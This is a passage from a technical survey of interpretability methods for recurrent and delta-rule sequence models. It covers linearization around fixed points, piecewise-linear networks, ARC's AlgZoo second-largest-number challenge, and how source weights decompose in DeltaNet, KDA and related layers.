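aₜ − eₜ = J(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + V(eₜ) xₜ.

J and V are the Jacobians of F at eₜ, so the linear system has no matrices of its own. It can use any number of regimes, even a continuous range of them, without extra parameters, whereas an ordinary switching system must have its number of regimes fixed in advance.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses. Two are the task errors of F and of the linear system. The third, Σ‖eₜ − F(eₜ)‖², is 0 only when every proposed point is a fixed point, and the fourth, Σ‖aₜ − hₜ‖², keeps the linear system's states close to those of F. Smith and colleagues gave the fixed-point loss a weight of 100, the state-closeness loss a weight of 10 or 20, and the task errors weights between 1 and 3.

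They tested the model on the three-bit memory task, using a 100-unit GRU over 25 steps. The baseline was an ordinary GRU linearized at its nearest fixed point. It received the true previous state at every step, because its errors would otherwise accumulate. The new linear system had a much smaller error, even though it ran through whole trials from its own states, which is a harder test.

In the other synthetic task, an ungated network of 128 units received two noisy streams of numbers and a constant signal that indicated which stream to add up. The trained model had one line of expansion points for each signal. In both cases a single eigenvalue was 1 and the others decayed quickly. The corresponding left eigenvector determines how much of each input accumulates. It overlapped strongly with the relevant stream and was almost perpendicular to the other, so the irrelevant stream had almost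 no lasting effect. The input selects the line, so an analyst can explain that choice without knowing the stored state. The error was again well below that of the standard method.

The model also replaced the GRU inside a larger network fitted to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making arm movements. Its Jacobians were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system described all the movements. This is ideal for path expansion, because there are no regimes to track.

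Joint training gave a good approximation on the memory task, but it also changed the GRU's solution. Ordinary training produced stable fixed points for the eight memories, with saddles between them. With joint training, the eight points became only marginally stable, with some eigenvalues very close to 1, and the saddles disappeared. This happened even when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of the ordinary GRU. The jointly trained network is easier to explain, but the explanation may not hold for the original one. In the task with two streams, joint training barely changed the solution.

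The nonlinearity remains, but it is now in the expansion network, which chooses eₜ from the whole previous state. If the network chooses among eight clusters of points, an analyst can list them. If eₜ moves continuously through a high-dimensional set, the linear system is no easier to interpret than the tangent recurrence of a run.

### Where the approximation fails

Linearization fails most directly when inputs are large. In the one-coordinate network, an input of −2 at the fixed point 0.96 takes the state to −0.08, but the linearization predicts 0.79. The network has lost the memory, while the linearization predicts that it survives.

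The fixed points also depend on the input. The sentiment studies searched for them with an input of zero, but a network reading text gets a new input at every token. Under a constant input below about −0.53, the one-coordinate network has no fixed point near 0.96, so the fixed points found at zero input can include memories that the actual input would erase.

Linearization also faces a theoretical objection. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a network behaves like its linearization near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, but an ideal line attractor needs an eigenvalue of 1. Smith and colleagues say that this has caused no major problem in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that analysts choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively and that linearization is not valid around slow points. Sussillo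 and Barak had argued that linearization is valid there as long as the drift is negligible during the task. The 2025 paper instead fits low-dimensional models that may be nonlinear. These models can cover several fixed points at once, but they lose the sum over routes.

The number of dimensions is probably the largest obstacle for language models. Sussillo and Barak used intentionally simple tasks and said it remained to be seen whether the method would help with higher-dimensional problems. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that piecing together an account of the network from separate linear regions becomes intractable when many directions of the state fail to settle. They studied networks that store several vectors and repeatedly compute a new one from them, so the stored content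 keeps moving between parts of the state. They used a single linearization and grouped its directions into subspaces that each hold one stored vector. In networks that had learned the tasks well, the eigenvalues closely matched those their theory predicts. However, the tasks required only linear functions of the stored vectors.

Classification needs far fewer lasting directions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies fixed-point analysis to networks that sort requests by purpose and describes a general pattern in which the stable states for N classes form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. With two classes, this shape is the line found in sentiment networks. A language model that treated 50,000 possible next tokens as classes in the same way would need 49,999 dimensions. The hidden states described so far have far fewer, so a language model must organize its memory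 differently. None of these studies linearized a language model around its fixed points, and the success on sentiment is little evidence of whether that would work.

Neuroscientists still use the method regularly. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) starts its search from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods and examines the eigenvalues at the 100 slowest points. According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Understanding one such network may therefore help explain much of the others, even though their individual routes differ.

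Other recent work builds the recurrence from linear pieces to avoid approximating smooth functions. For example, *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes networks in which only P units are nonlinear, so they have at most 2ᴾ regimes, each with exactly linear dynamics.

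## What is gained and lost when a network is built from linear pieces?

When an analyst linearizes a trained LSTM or GRU, the approximation gets worse as the state moves away from the chosen point. A network built from exactly linear pieces has no such error inside a piece, but the analyst still has to know which piece applies at each step. In some designs this depends only on the current token, while in others it also depends on the hidden state, and so can depend on everything the network has read.

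### When the input chooses the linear map

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, gave every possible token x its own matrix W(x) and its own vector b(x):

hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

A fixed matrix and a constant turn the hidden state into logits. The network has no tanh, gate or other nonlinear function before the final softmax. Unrolled from its trained initial state h₀, it gives

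hₜ = W(xₜ) … W(x₁) h₀ + Σᵢ W(xₜ) … W(xᵢ₊₁) b(xᵢ).

Sun and Lu's n-gram expansion has the same form, but it only approximates their trained networks, whereas the sum here is exact. Each token's term depends only on that token and the ones after it, so a string of letters adds the same vector to the state whatever came before it.

Foerster and colleagues used the sum to explain single predictions of a network that reads text letter by letter. After "annual reve", the network predicted "n", as in "revenue". The terms for "reve" alone favoured "r", as in "reverse", but adding the terms for "annual" changed the prediction to "n". When they limited the network to its most recent terms, predictions improved quickly as the limit rose to about ten letters and then levelled off, so most of the useful context was recent.

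The network did about as well as standard ones on Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The table gives the prediction error in bits per character (lower is better). The other networks' figures come from an earlier study that used the same tuning procedure.

| Parameters | Tanh network | GRU | LSTM | Input-switched network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
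| 320,000 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The switching is essential. A version with one matrix for all letters had an error of 3.1 bits regardless of its size. Adding a nonlinear output layer reduced the error to 2.15 bits.

### The cost of one matrix per token

The switched network did worse than the LSTM when there were more kinds of token. When Foerster and colleagues split Text8 into pairs of letters (729 possible tokens), the LSTM had an error of 3.4 bits per pair and the switched network 3.55, at about 1.3 million parameters each. They suggest this is because the 729 matrices have to share the parameters, which makes each matrix small. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger collection of text that they read byte by byte, their best LSTM reached 1.1 bits per character with 44 million parameters, and the switched network reached 1.36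 with 41 million.

The design is impractical for a modern vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 512 hidden units, the matrices of a single layer would hold about 13 billion numbers. A second layer is also a problem because it receives vectors instead of tokens, so it has no finite list of inputs to assign matrices to. Foerster and colleagues suggest building the matrices from shared factors or generating them with another network. mLSTM, whose gates also depend only on the input, avoids the large parameter count by using a single number where this design has a full matrix.

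### Reading the matrices

We can write the hidden state in any basis without changing what the network computes, because no operation acts on individual coordinates. The same change would alter a tanh network's output, since tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Foerster and colleagues used a change of basis to explain a 35-unit network completely. Its task was to track the nesting depth, from 0 to 5, of two types of bracket, and to report each depth one step late.

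In the right basis, the state stores the depth of each bracket type as six numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The matrix for "[" moves the 1 for square brackets forward one place, unless the depth is already 5, and doesn't change the round-bracket depth. The matrix for "]" moves the 1 back. Twelve coordinates hold the current depths, twelve hold the previous ones for the output, and the other eleven have no noticeable effect.

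The sum over tokens can be much less informative than the matrices. For example, a network with one coordinate can compute parity by starting at 1 and multiplying its state by −1 when it reads a 1 and by 1 when it reads a 0. Every b(x) is zero. The state ends at 1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number. The sum is exact, but the whole answer appears in the initial state's term and every token's term is zero, because the tokens act only by multiplying the state. The two multipliers fully explain the network. Because they are properties of the weights, not of a single run, the design meets the separability requirement even where the list of contributions is useless.

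### When the state chooses the linear map

A ReLU network also consists of linear pieces, because each unit is either on or off:

hₜ = ReLU(R hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ).

Let Dₜ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on at step t and a 0 for each unit that is off. The list of these matrices over a run is its activation pattern. Holding the pattern fixed makes the run linear:

hₜ = Σᵢ Dₜ R Dₜ₋₁ R … Dᵢ₊₁ R Dᵢ W xᵢ.

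For tanh, fixing the ratio of output to input gave the inputs different credits than taking the slope did. For the ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same number, 1 or 0, so the two methods agree. Their shared linear description also holds for any change to the input that leaves the same units on. For example, take hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with h₀ = 0 and inputs 1 and −0.5. The output is 0.5, and the two inputs contribute 1 and −0.5. If the second input changes to −0.9, the fixed pattern of active units gives the correct output, 0.1. If it changes to −2, the unit turns off and the output is 0, but the fixed pattern gives −1.

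The drawback is that a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns at each step and up to 2ⁿᵀ over T steps. Sixteen units and ten steps allow about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Many never occur, but which ones do depends on the state, and therefore on all the earlier tokens. Fixing the pattern hides that dependence, as fixing an LSTM's gates does.

### Limiting the nonlinearity to a few units

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reduced the number of patterns by applying the ReLU to only some of the units:

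hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + W Φ(hₜ₋₁) + C xₜ + b.

The function Φ applies a ReLU to the last P coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, and A is a diagonal matrix. A network with P = 3 has only eight linear regions, however many linear units it has. The number of possible sequences of regions still grows over time, but an analyst can study the eight matrices, one per region, individually.

The original purpose was to model physical systems from recordings of their behaviour. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, instead used the design to measure how much nonlinearity a task needs. They kept the number of units fixed and varied P. The table shows average results for 50 units, along with LSTMs and GRUs where they tested them:

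| Task | P = 0 | P = 3 | P = 50 | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: symbols recalled | 58% | 92% | 39% | 54% | 69% |
| Addition: mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Integration under two rules: accuracy | About 50% | About 95% | About 95% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the addition task, a network reads a stream of random numbers and must add the two that are marked. Brenner and Koppe prove that a purely linear network can't do this. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each number's weight depends only on its position. The task requires a weight of 1 for marked numbers and 0 for the rest, but the markers' positions change from one sequence to the next. The proof assumes the same linear map at every step. If the marker determined which map was applied, as in Foerster and colleagues' design, the difficulty would disappear. One trained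 network with two nonlinear units stayed in a single linear region while its state drifted slowly towards the answer, except when a marked number briefly pushed the state into another region. The state then returned on a path shifted by the right amount.

In the copying task, a network must repeat eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps. A network with one nonlinear unit could do this perfectly. It read and repeated the symbols in one of its two linear regions and stored them in the other, where the state followed a long cycle and its position in the cycle encoded the sequence. When the delay varied, networks needed a different strategy, and recall passed through several regions.

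In the integration task, a cue at the start tells the network whether to report the sign of the evidence or its opposite. A linear network can follow either rule, but not both, because the cue can shift the network's state but cannot reverse the effect of later inputs. A network with one nonlinear unit and one linear unit reached up to 96% accuracy, with the nonlinear unit selecting the linear region for the current rule.

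Brenner and Koppe found the same mechanism when they trained networks to predict both a rat's choices under two rules and the activity of its neurons. In networks with over 99% accuracy, 97% of trials on average fell into regions that served only one rule, compared with 32% in unsuccessful networks. They describe linear networks as performing at chance on this task too, but their detailed results show about 87% accuracy.

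### Where more or fewer nonlinear units helped

Networks with 0 and 100 nonlinear units classified the sentiment of film reviews equally well, within statistical error. The state moved along a single slow direction, like the line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in ordinary recurrent networks. However, the words had passed through a nonlinear MLP before reaching the recurrence. Performance on recognizing handwritten digits and spoken commands was slightly better with some nonlinear units, but worse when all the units were nonlinear.

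SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, needed many more nonlinear units. Brenner and Koppe used one network of 128 units to read the command and another to write the actions. Linear networks got 20% to 30% of sequences right, and results were still unreliable with up to four nonlinear units in each network. Accuracy was over 99.9% with 32 nonlinear units in each, and about 96% when all 128 were nonlinear. The nonlinearity mattered mostly in the writing network. Accuracy could reach 99% with a linear reading network if the writing network had 64 nonlinear units, but it stayed below 80% with a linear writing network, however many nonlinear units the reading network had.

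Which networks did best also depended on the amount of training data. Brenner and Koppe trained single networks on 11 tasks adapted from neuroscience. With 20 examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units clearly beat both linear and fully nonlinear ones. With 500 examples per task, the fully nonlinear networks did best.

I think fully nonlinear networks did poorly mostly because of problems in training. Their training error fluctuated more, and in many of them, units moved so far from zero that the ReLU never switched, which made those units linear again. The best network on the addition task was fully nonlinear, although the typical fully nonlinear network did worse than a sparse one.

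The comparison with LSTMs and GRUs is weak evidence about architecture. The almost-linear networks were trained with an extra penalty that encourages half of their units to preserve what they store, which directly helps in a copying task. All the networks had a single recurrent layer of at most 128 units. Brenner and Koppe add that these mechanisms may combine in more complex ways in language.

### How few pieces can a network have?

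Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use fixed points to derive a lower limit on network size. Inside one region the update is h → Fh + b, so a fixed point must solve (I − F)h = b, where I is the identity matrix. This equation has one solution except in degenerate cases. A network that must reproduce Q separate fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions, and at least log₂ Q ReLU units, rounded up.

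For example, the network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), which stores one bit, has three fixed points, so a piecewise-linear copy needs three regions and two ReLUs. One such copy clips 2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ to the range from −1 to 1, which puts the fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. In the regions around −1 and 1, the update returns a constant, so the token that stored the bit gets a source weight of exactly zero. The region holds the bit, as in the linearized smooth network, even though the pieces are now exact.

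Training may not find a solution with few ReLUs even when one exists, so Tamura and Tanaka trained networks with ten ReLUs and made some of them linear afterwards. Making a ReLU linear merges neighbouring regions, and they rejected any choice that would merge two regions with different fixed points. They then retrained the network from its existing weights while gradually turning the selected ReLUs into linear units.

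The table compares this with training a small network directly, over 30 starting points. The Chua and Dadras systems are chaotic and have three variables. The flip-flop task is the bit-storing task Sussillo and Barak used. A run succeeds if it reaches a minimal network that also reproduces the target behaviour.

| Task | Direct training | Reduce and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
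| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit flip-flop, 4 ReLUs | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit flip-flop, 6 ReLUs | 29% | 78% |

The method did much better than direct training but still usually failed on the two hardest systems. The search for ReLUs to remove took a median of 0.2 seconds with 10 ReLUs and 10.2 seconds with 14, so an exhaustive search would be infeasible with hundreds. As with Smith and colleagues' joint training, an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original.

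### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The networks above are easier to analyse because their designers limited the nonlinearity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI alignment research, tested how well ordinary ReLU networks can be analysed when they are small. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that are trained to read a list of random numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

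These networks use the ReLU recurrence above without bias terms. A network with d units that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters. That is 10 parameters for two units and two numbers, 32 for four units and three numbers, and 432 for 16 units and ten numbers.

Under ARC's unusually strict standard of explanation, an analyst must estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. One test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A harder test adds up the bits of surprise in the explanation, such as the outcome of each check on the weights, and any surprise left about the network's accuracy. For a full explanation, this total should not exceed the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network.

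### Ten parameters

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this task by hand, and it is small enough to understand completely. After reading x₀, its two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Their difference is now x₁ − x₀, and its sign shows which number is smaller.

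The trained network is a distorted version of this. The difference between its two logits is a piecewise-linear function of the two inputs, with six pieces, each of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with both coefficients positive. In four of the pieces, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients must be nearly equal for the network to be accurate, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network errs only in the thin wedge between its decision boundary and the line x₀ = x₁, which gives an estimated error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

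The checks on the weights add up to about 40 bits of surprise, and ARC considers the network fully understood. But the analysis went through the pieces one by one, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. As the list got longer, the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights.

### Thirty-two parameters

The network for three numbers is 98.5% accurate and has too many pieces for ARC to accept a full enumeration as an explanation. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries among the weights, so checking one piece also covers others. Their method of estimating the accuracy is about as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are about the smallest one. The analysis also led them to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

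### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The network for ten numbers is 95.3% accurate, and neither approach was enough to explain it. ARC looked instead for groups of units with a recognizable job. After rescaling, two of the units depend almost only on each other and on the input:

a ← ReLU(a + b), b ← ReLU(x − a − b).

Their sum is the largest number so far (or 0 if all have been negative). If the list starts with 1, 3, 2, the two units go through these values:

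| Number read | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Unit a holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit b holds how much the latest number raised it. Three more units use a and b. One computes the maximum so far minus the latest number. The other two compute the same difference, but each leaves one particular earlier number out of the maximum. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

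This accounts for five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five units are approximate, with larger errors for the more complex ones. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights. It has posed the problem as an open challenge and says that, for most of the larger networks in the collection, an estimate that matched random sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

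Readers who took up the challenge have made partial progress. One reader closely approximated four units with a linear formula. Its inputs are the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared, and its coefficients change with that time. Another reader set all the numbers except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. This suggests the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers.

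On these simplified lists, the activation pattern was quite stable once a large number had appeared. The second reader held the pattern fixed and multiplied the remaining steps into one matrix for each possible pair of positions for the two numbers, giving 90 matrices. When the largest number came first, three directions in the output accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation in the logits. When the second-largest came first, one direction accounted for 87% to 93%. In this restricted setting, fixing the pattern gives a path expansion that a person can read.

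However, ordinary lists contain ten nonzero numbers, and the reader found the patterns by running the network. To meet ARC's standard, an analyst would have to derive the patterns from the weights and use them to estimate the network's accuracy. As of October 2026, no one appears to have found a complete solution.

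## Are delta-rule models nonlinear in their state?

The update in a delta-rule model is linear in the memory, even though it compares the new content with what the memory already returns. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes an early delta-rule model, the Delta Net, as taking its previous memory into account in each new write. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the hidden state determines which linear map comes next. Delta-rule models are still hard to expand because their transition matrices, which multiply the old state at each step, mix coordinates and don't commute.

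### Correcting the memory

Delta-rule models build on linear attention. For each token, linear attention adds the product of a value vector vₜ and a key vector kₜ to a matrix, as mLSTM does, but without gates:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

The memory S has one row per value coordinate and one column per key coordinate, and the output oₜ is the result of reading it with the query qₜ. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that such a memory can hold only a limited number of pairs without interference. Two stored pairs don't interfere only if their keys are perpendicular, and at most d keys with d coordinates can be perpendicular to each other. If all keys have length 1, reading the memory with kⱼ returns vⱼ plus (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ for every other stored pair i.

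Their remedy adapts the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, and writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

The write strength βₜ is a sigmoid of the layer's input. When βₜ = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one, so Sₜkₜ = vₜ, and when βₜ = 0, the memory does not change.

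### Why the update is linear

Multiplying out the bracket gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

The old memory appears once, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the current input. If two different memories receive the same token, the difference between them is multiplied by I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ, whatever the memories contain. In a tanh network, the amount by which the same input shrinks a difference depends on the stored values.

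Delta-rule layers therefore meet the linearity requirement once the keys, values and write strengths are fixed. They also meet the separability requirement, because the layer computes all three from its input, not its memory. Schlag and colleagues caution that above the first layer, the input already carries information from the whole context, as it does in transformers.

Unrolling the recurrence from an empty memory and reading it with qₜ gives a sum over tokens, in which the source weight of vᵢ is

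βᵢ kᵢᵀ (I − βᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁ᵀ) … (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) qₜ.

This is a row vector times matrices times a column vector, so it is a single number, like an attention weight. In the LSTM, each token needed a matrix instead. The source weight of token i depends on its own key, the keys and write strengths of later tokens, and the query. It doesn't depend on any token's value or on the layer's inputs before token i.

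In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show that the same memory can also be written exactly as Sₜ, the sum of uᵢkᵢᵀ, where uᵢ = βᵢ(vᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁kᵢ). Each uᵢ gets the weight kᵢ·qₜ, as in plain linear attention, but it also contains parts of all the earlier values, which it subtracts. Treating uᵢ as token i's own content would therefore credit that token with removing material that other tokens had supplied.

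### Order matters

In current versions the keys have length 1. The matrix I − βkkᵀ then multiplies content along k by 1 − β and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. Two such matrices, with keys k and k′ and write strengths β and β′, commute only if

ββ′(k·k′)(kk′ᵀ − k′kᵀ) = 0,

which requires the keys to be perpendicular or parallel, or one of the write strengths to be 0.

Suppose a delta-rule layer writes v₁ with key k₁ = (1, 0), then v₂ with key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both at write strength 1. Reading the memory with q = (1, 0) returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, because the second write removed 36% of the first value along q. If the layer writes the two pairs in the opposite order, the same query returns v₁ alone. Plain linear attention would return v₁ + 0.6v₂ in either order.

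Now add a third token with k₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The output becomes

0.4608v₁ − 0.168v₂ + 0.8v₃.

Token 2 has a negative weight, which a softmax cannot produce. The weight is negative because token 3's key points between the query and token 2's key, and token 3's correction removed more of v₂ along the query direction than was there.

### Chains of key overlaps

Multiplying out the brackets in the weight of v₁ gives four terms:

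1 − (k₁·k₂)(k₂·q) − (k₁·k₃)(k₃·q) + (k₁·k₂)(k₂·k₃)(k₃·q)
= 1 − 0.36 − 0.64 + 0.4608 = 0.4608.

Each term is a chain of overlaps that runs from token 1 to the query, directly or through later tokens. On their own, tokens 2 and 3 would remove 0.36 and 0.64, which together would leave nothing. But their keys overlap by 0.96, so token 2 has already removed much of what token 3 would remove, and the last term adds back the amount counted twice.

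In general, there is one chain for every subset of the later tokens. A chain's size is the product of the overlaps along it and the write strengths of its tokens, and its sign is negative if it passes through an odd number of later tokens. That makes 2ᵗ⁻ⁱ chains, as many as the routes in an LSTM with everything held fixed.

The total can be computed without summing the chains one by one. The computation starts with p equal to the query and works backwards through the text, replacing p by p − βⱼ(kⱼ·p)kⱼ at each token j. Yang and colleagues also give a single formula for all the weights of a text. Let L be the matrix whose entry for token i and an earlier token j is βᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), with zeros elsewhere. The source weights are the matrix of query-key overlaps times (I + L)⁻¹, with each column then scaled by that token's write strength. The inverse equals I − L + L² − …, and the power Lᵐ sums over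 all the chains that pass through m later tokens.

Whether the chains explain anything depends on how many tokens the layer has read. Suppose the keys are random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, a common size for one head, every write strength is 1, and the query equals one token's key. After ten more tokens, the chains through one later token would add up to about −0.08 on average and those through two to about 0.003, so the short chains would account for nearly all of the result. After 1,000 more tokens, the average totals for chains through zero, one, two and three later tokens would be 1, −7.8, 30.5 and −79. The expansion would still be exact, but its terms would cancel to about 0.0004, so no term would be informative by itself.

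Trained keys are not random and may overlap more than random ones. The model, which Yang and colleagues call DeltaNet, passes its keys through SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex KDA* that this can bias keys towards positive entries.

### Where each variant puts its decay

DeltaNet can replace the value stored under one key, but it has no way to clear the memory as a whole. Yang and colleagues suspected that this was why it coped poorly with texts longer than those in training. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the entire old memory by a number αₜ before the correction:

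Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

Each decay is a scalar, so it commutes with every matrix and can move to the front of the product. The source weight is then αᵢ₊₁ … αₜ times the DeltaNet weight. An analyst can therefore study forgetting and overwriting separately, and the logarithm of the forgetting factor is a sum with one term per token, as in mLSTM.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), introduced in 2025, gives each key coordinate its own decay. Its transition matrix is Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ), where αₜ is the vector of decays. The source weight is still one number, because the decays also act on the key side. But Siems and colleagues show that the two factors commute only if all the key's nonzero coordinates have the same decay, so in general we can no longer move the decays to the front of the product.

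In the three-token example, suppose the layer erases the second key coordinate just before token 3's correction and changes nothing else. The weight of v₁ falls from 0.4608 to 0.2304, although k₁ and the query are both zero in that coordinate. Token 2's correction had moved part of v₁ there, and token 3's would have moved some of it back. Erasing the coordinate one step earlier would have had no effect.

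*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related design. In the orientation used here, Siems and colleagues write its transition as Diag(αₜ) − (eₜ ⊙ kₜ)kₜᵀ, where eₜ is a vector of erase strengths. The model applies the decay alongside the correction, which it computes from the memory before any decay.

Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, keep KDA's decay and split β into two gates. An erase gate bₜ selects the key coordinates through which the layer looks up old content, and a write gate wₜ selects the value coordinates that it stores:

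Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − (bₜ ⊙ kₜ)kₜᵀ) + (wₜ ⊙ vₜ)kₜᵀ.

The source weight is one number that now multiplies wᵢ ⊙ vᵢ, which depends only on the input at token i. If all the entries of both gates equal β, the layer is KDA. If the decays are equal as well, it is Gated DeltaNet. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also gives each coordinate its own write strength, but it scales the key and the value by the square root of that strength, which keeps the correction symmetric and allows it to reuse KDA's training software.

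In *DeltaProduct* (2025), each token makes several corrections in a row, each with its own key, value and write strength, so the token's transition matrix is a product of factors I − βkkᵀ, one per correction. If every token makes three corrections, each token has three source weights, one for each value it writes, and every later token multiplies each of those weights by three more factors.

| Layer | Transition matrix | Where decay acts | Source weight |
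|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ | Nowhere | One number |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | On the whole memory | One number, from which the decays factor out |
| KDA | Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) | On each key coordinate, before the correction | One number, with decays and overlaps entangled |
| RWKV-7 | Diag(α) − (e ⊙ k)kᵀ | On each key coordinate, alongside the correction | One number, entangled |
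| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Diag(α)(I − (b ⊙ k)kᵀ) | On each key coordinate, before the correction | One number, entangled, for the gated value |
| DeltaProduct | Product of several factors I − βkkᵀ | Nowhere, or on the whole memory in its gated version | One number for each value the token writes |

Gated DeltaNet is the easiest of the gated versions to analyse, and its loss in quality seems modest. Sun and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on common-sense and reading questions. Average accuracy was 52.8% for Gated DeltaNet, 53.2% for KDA and 54.0% for their own layer, with one training run each. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used a similar set of tests, and Gated DeltaNet-2 was the best of the recurrent layers they trained, with 53.1% against 52.3% for KDA. Siems and colleagues then followed the same training recipe, and their KDA reached 54.1%. They suggest that their different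 decay gate may explain part of the gap. The gap between these two KDA results is larger than the gaps between layer types within either comparison, so these figures are not enough to tell which type is better.

All these layers also retrieve values linearly in the query, which limits them in a way that no choice of their gates can fix. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three keys, where k₁ = k₂ + k₃. The memory always returns for k₁ the sum of what it returns for k₂ and k₃. If the right answer is "yes" for k₂ and k₃ and "no" for k₁, the layer must get at least one of the three wrong. The paper adds a second memory that keeps a running average of the first, and a query-dependent gate that combines the two. Both memories are linear in the stored values, so each value still has a single source weight.

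### What the mixing makes possible

The property that makes these models hard to expand also lets them solve tasks that diagonal recurrences can't. State tracking requires a model to apply a sequence of changes to something it remembers, as in a shell game, where the player follows shells while someone swaps them. Swapping the first two shells and then the last two gives a different arrangement than making the same swaps in the opposite order. Siems and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Shakerinava and colleagues that one layer with diagonal transitions, at finite precision, can track a finite system of reversible changes if and only if the order of the changes doesn't matter.

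A delta-rule layer can perform a swap if β may go up to 2 instead of 1. At β = 2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ is a reflection that flips the sign of content along k and keeps the rest. With k = (1, −1)/√2, it exchanges two coordinates. If every input is either a swap or no change, one DeltaNet layer is enough.

A delta-rule model can compute parity with one key. Suppose the first token writes a value v, every 1 in the string has β = 2 and a value of zero, and every 0 has β = 0. The memory then returns v after an even number of 1s and −v after an odd number. As in the one-coordinate parity network, the list of contributions is useless, because every token except the first contributes nothing and the answer is the sign of the first token's source weight. The chain expansion is worse because its terms are huge and mostly cancel. With twenty 1s, the chains through 13 of them sum to −635 million, the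 chains through 14 sum to 635 million, and the sum over all chains is exactly 1.

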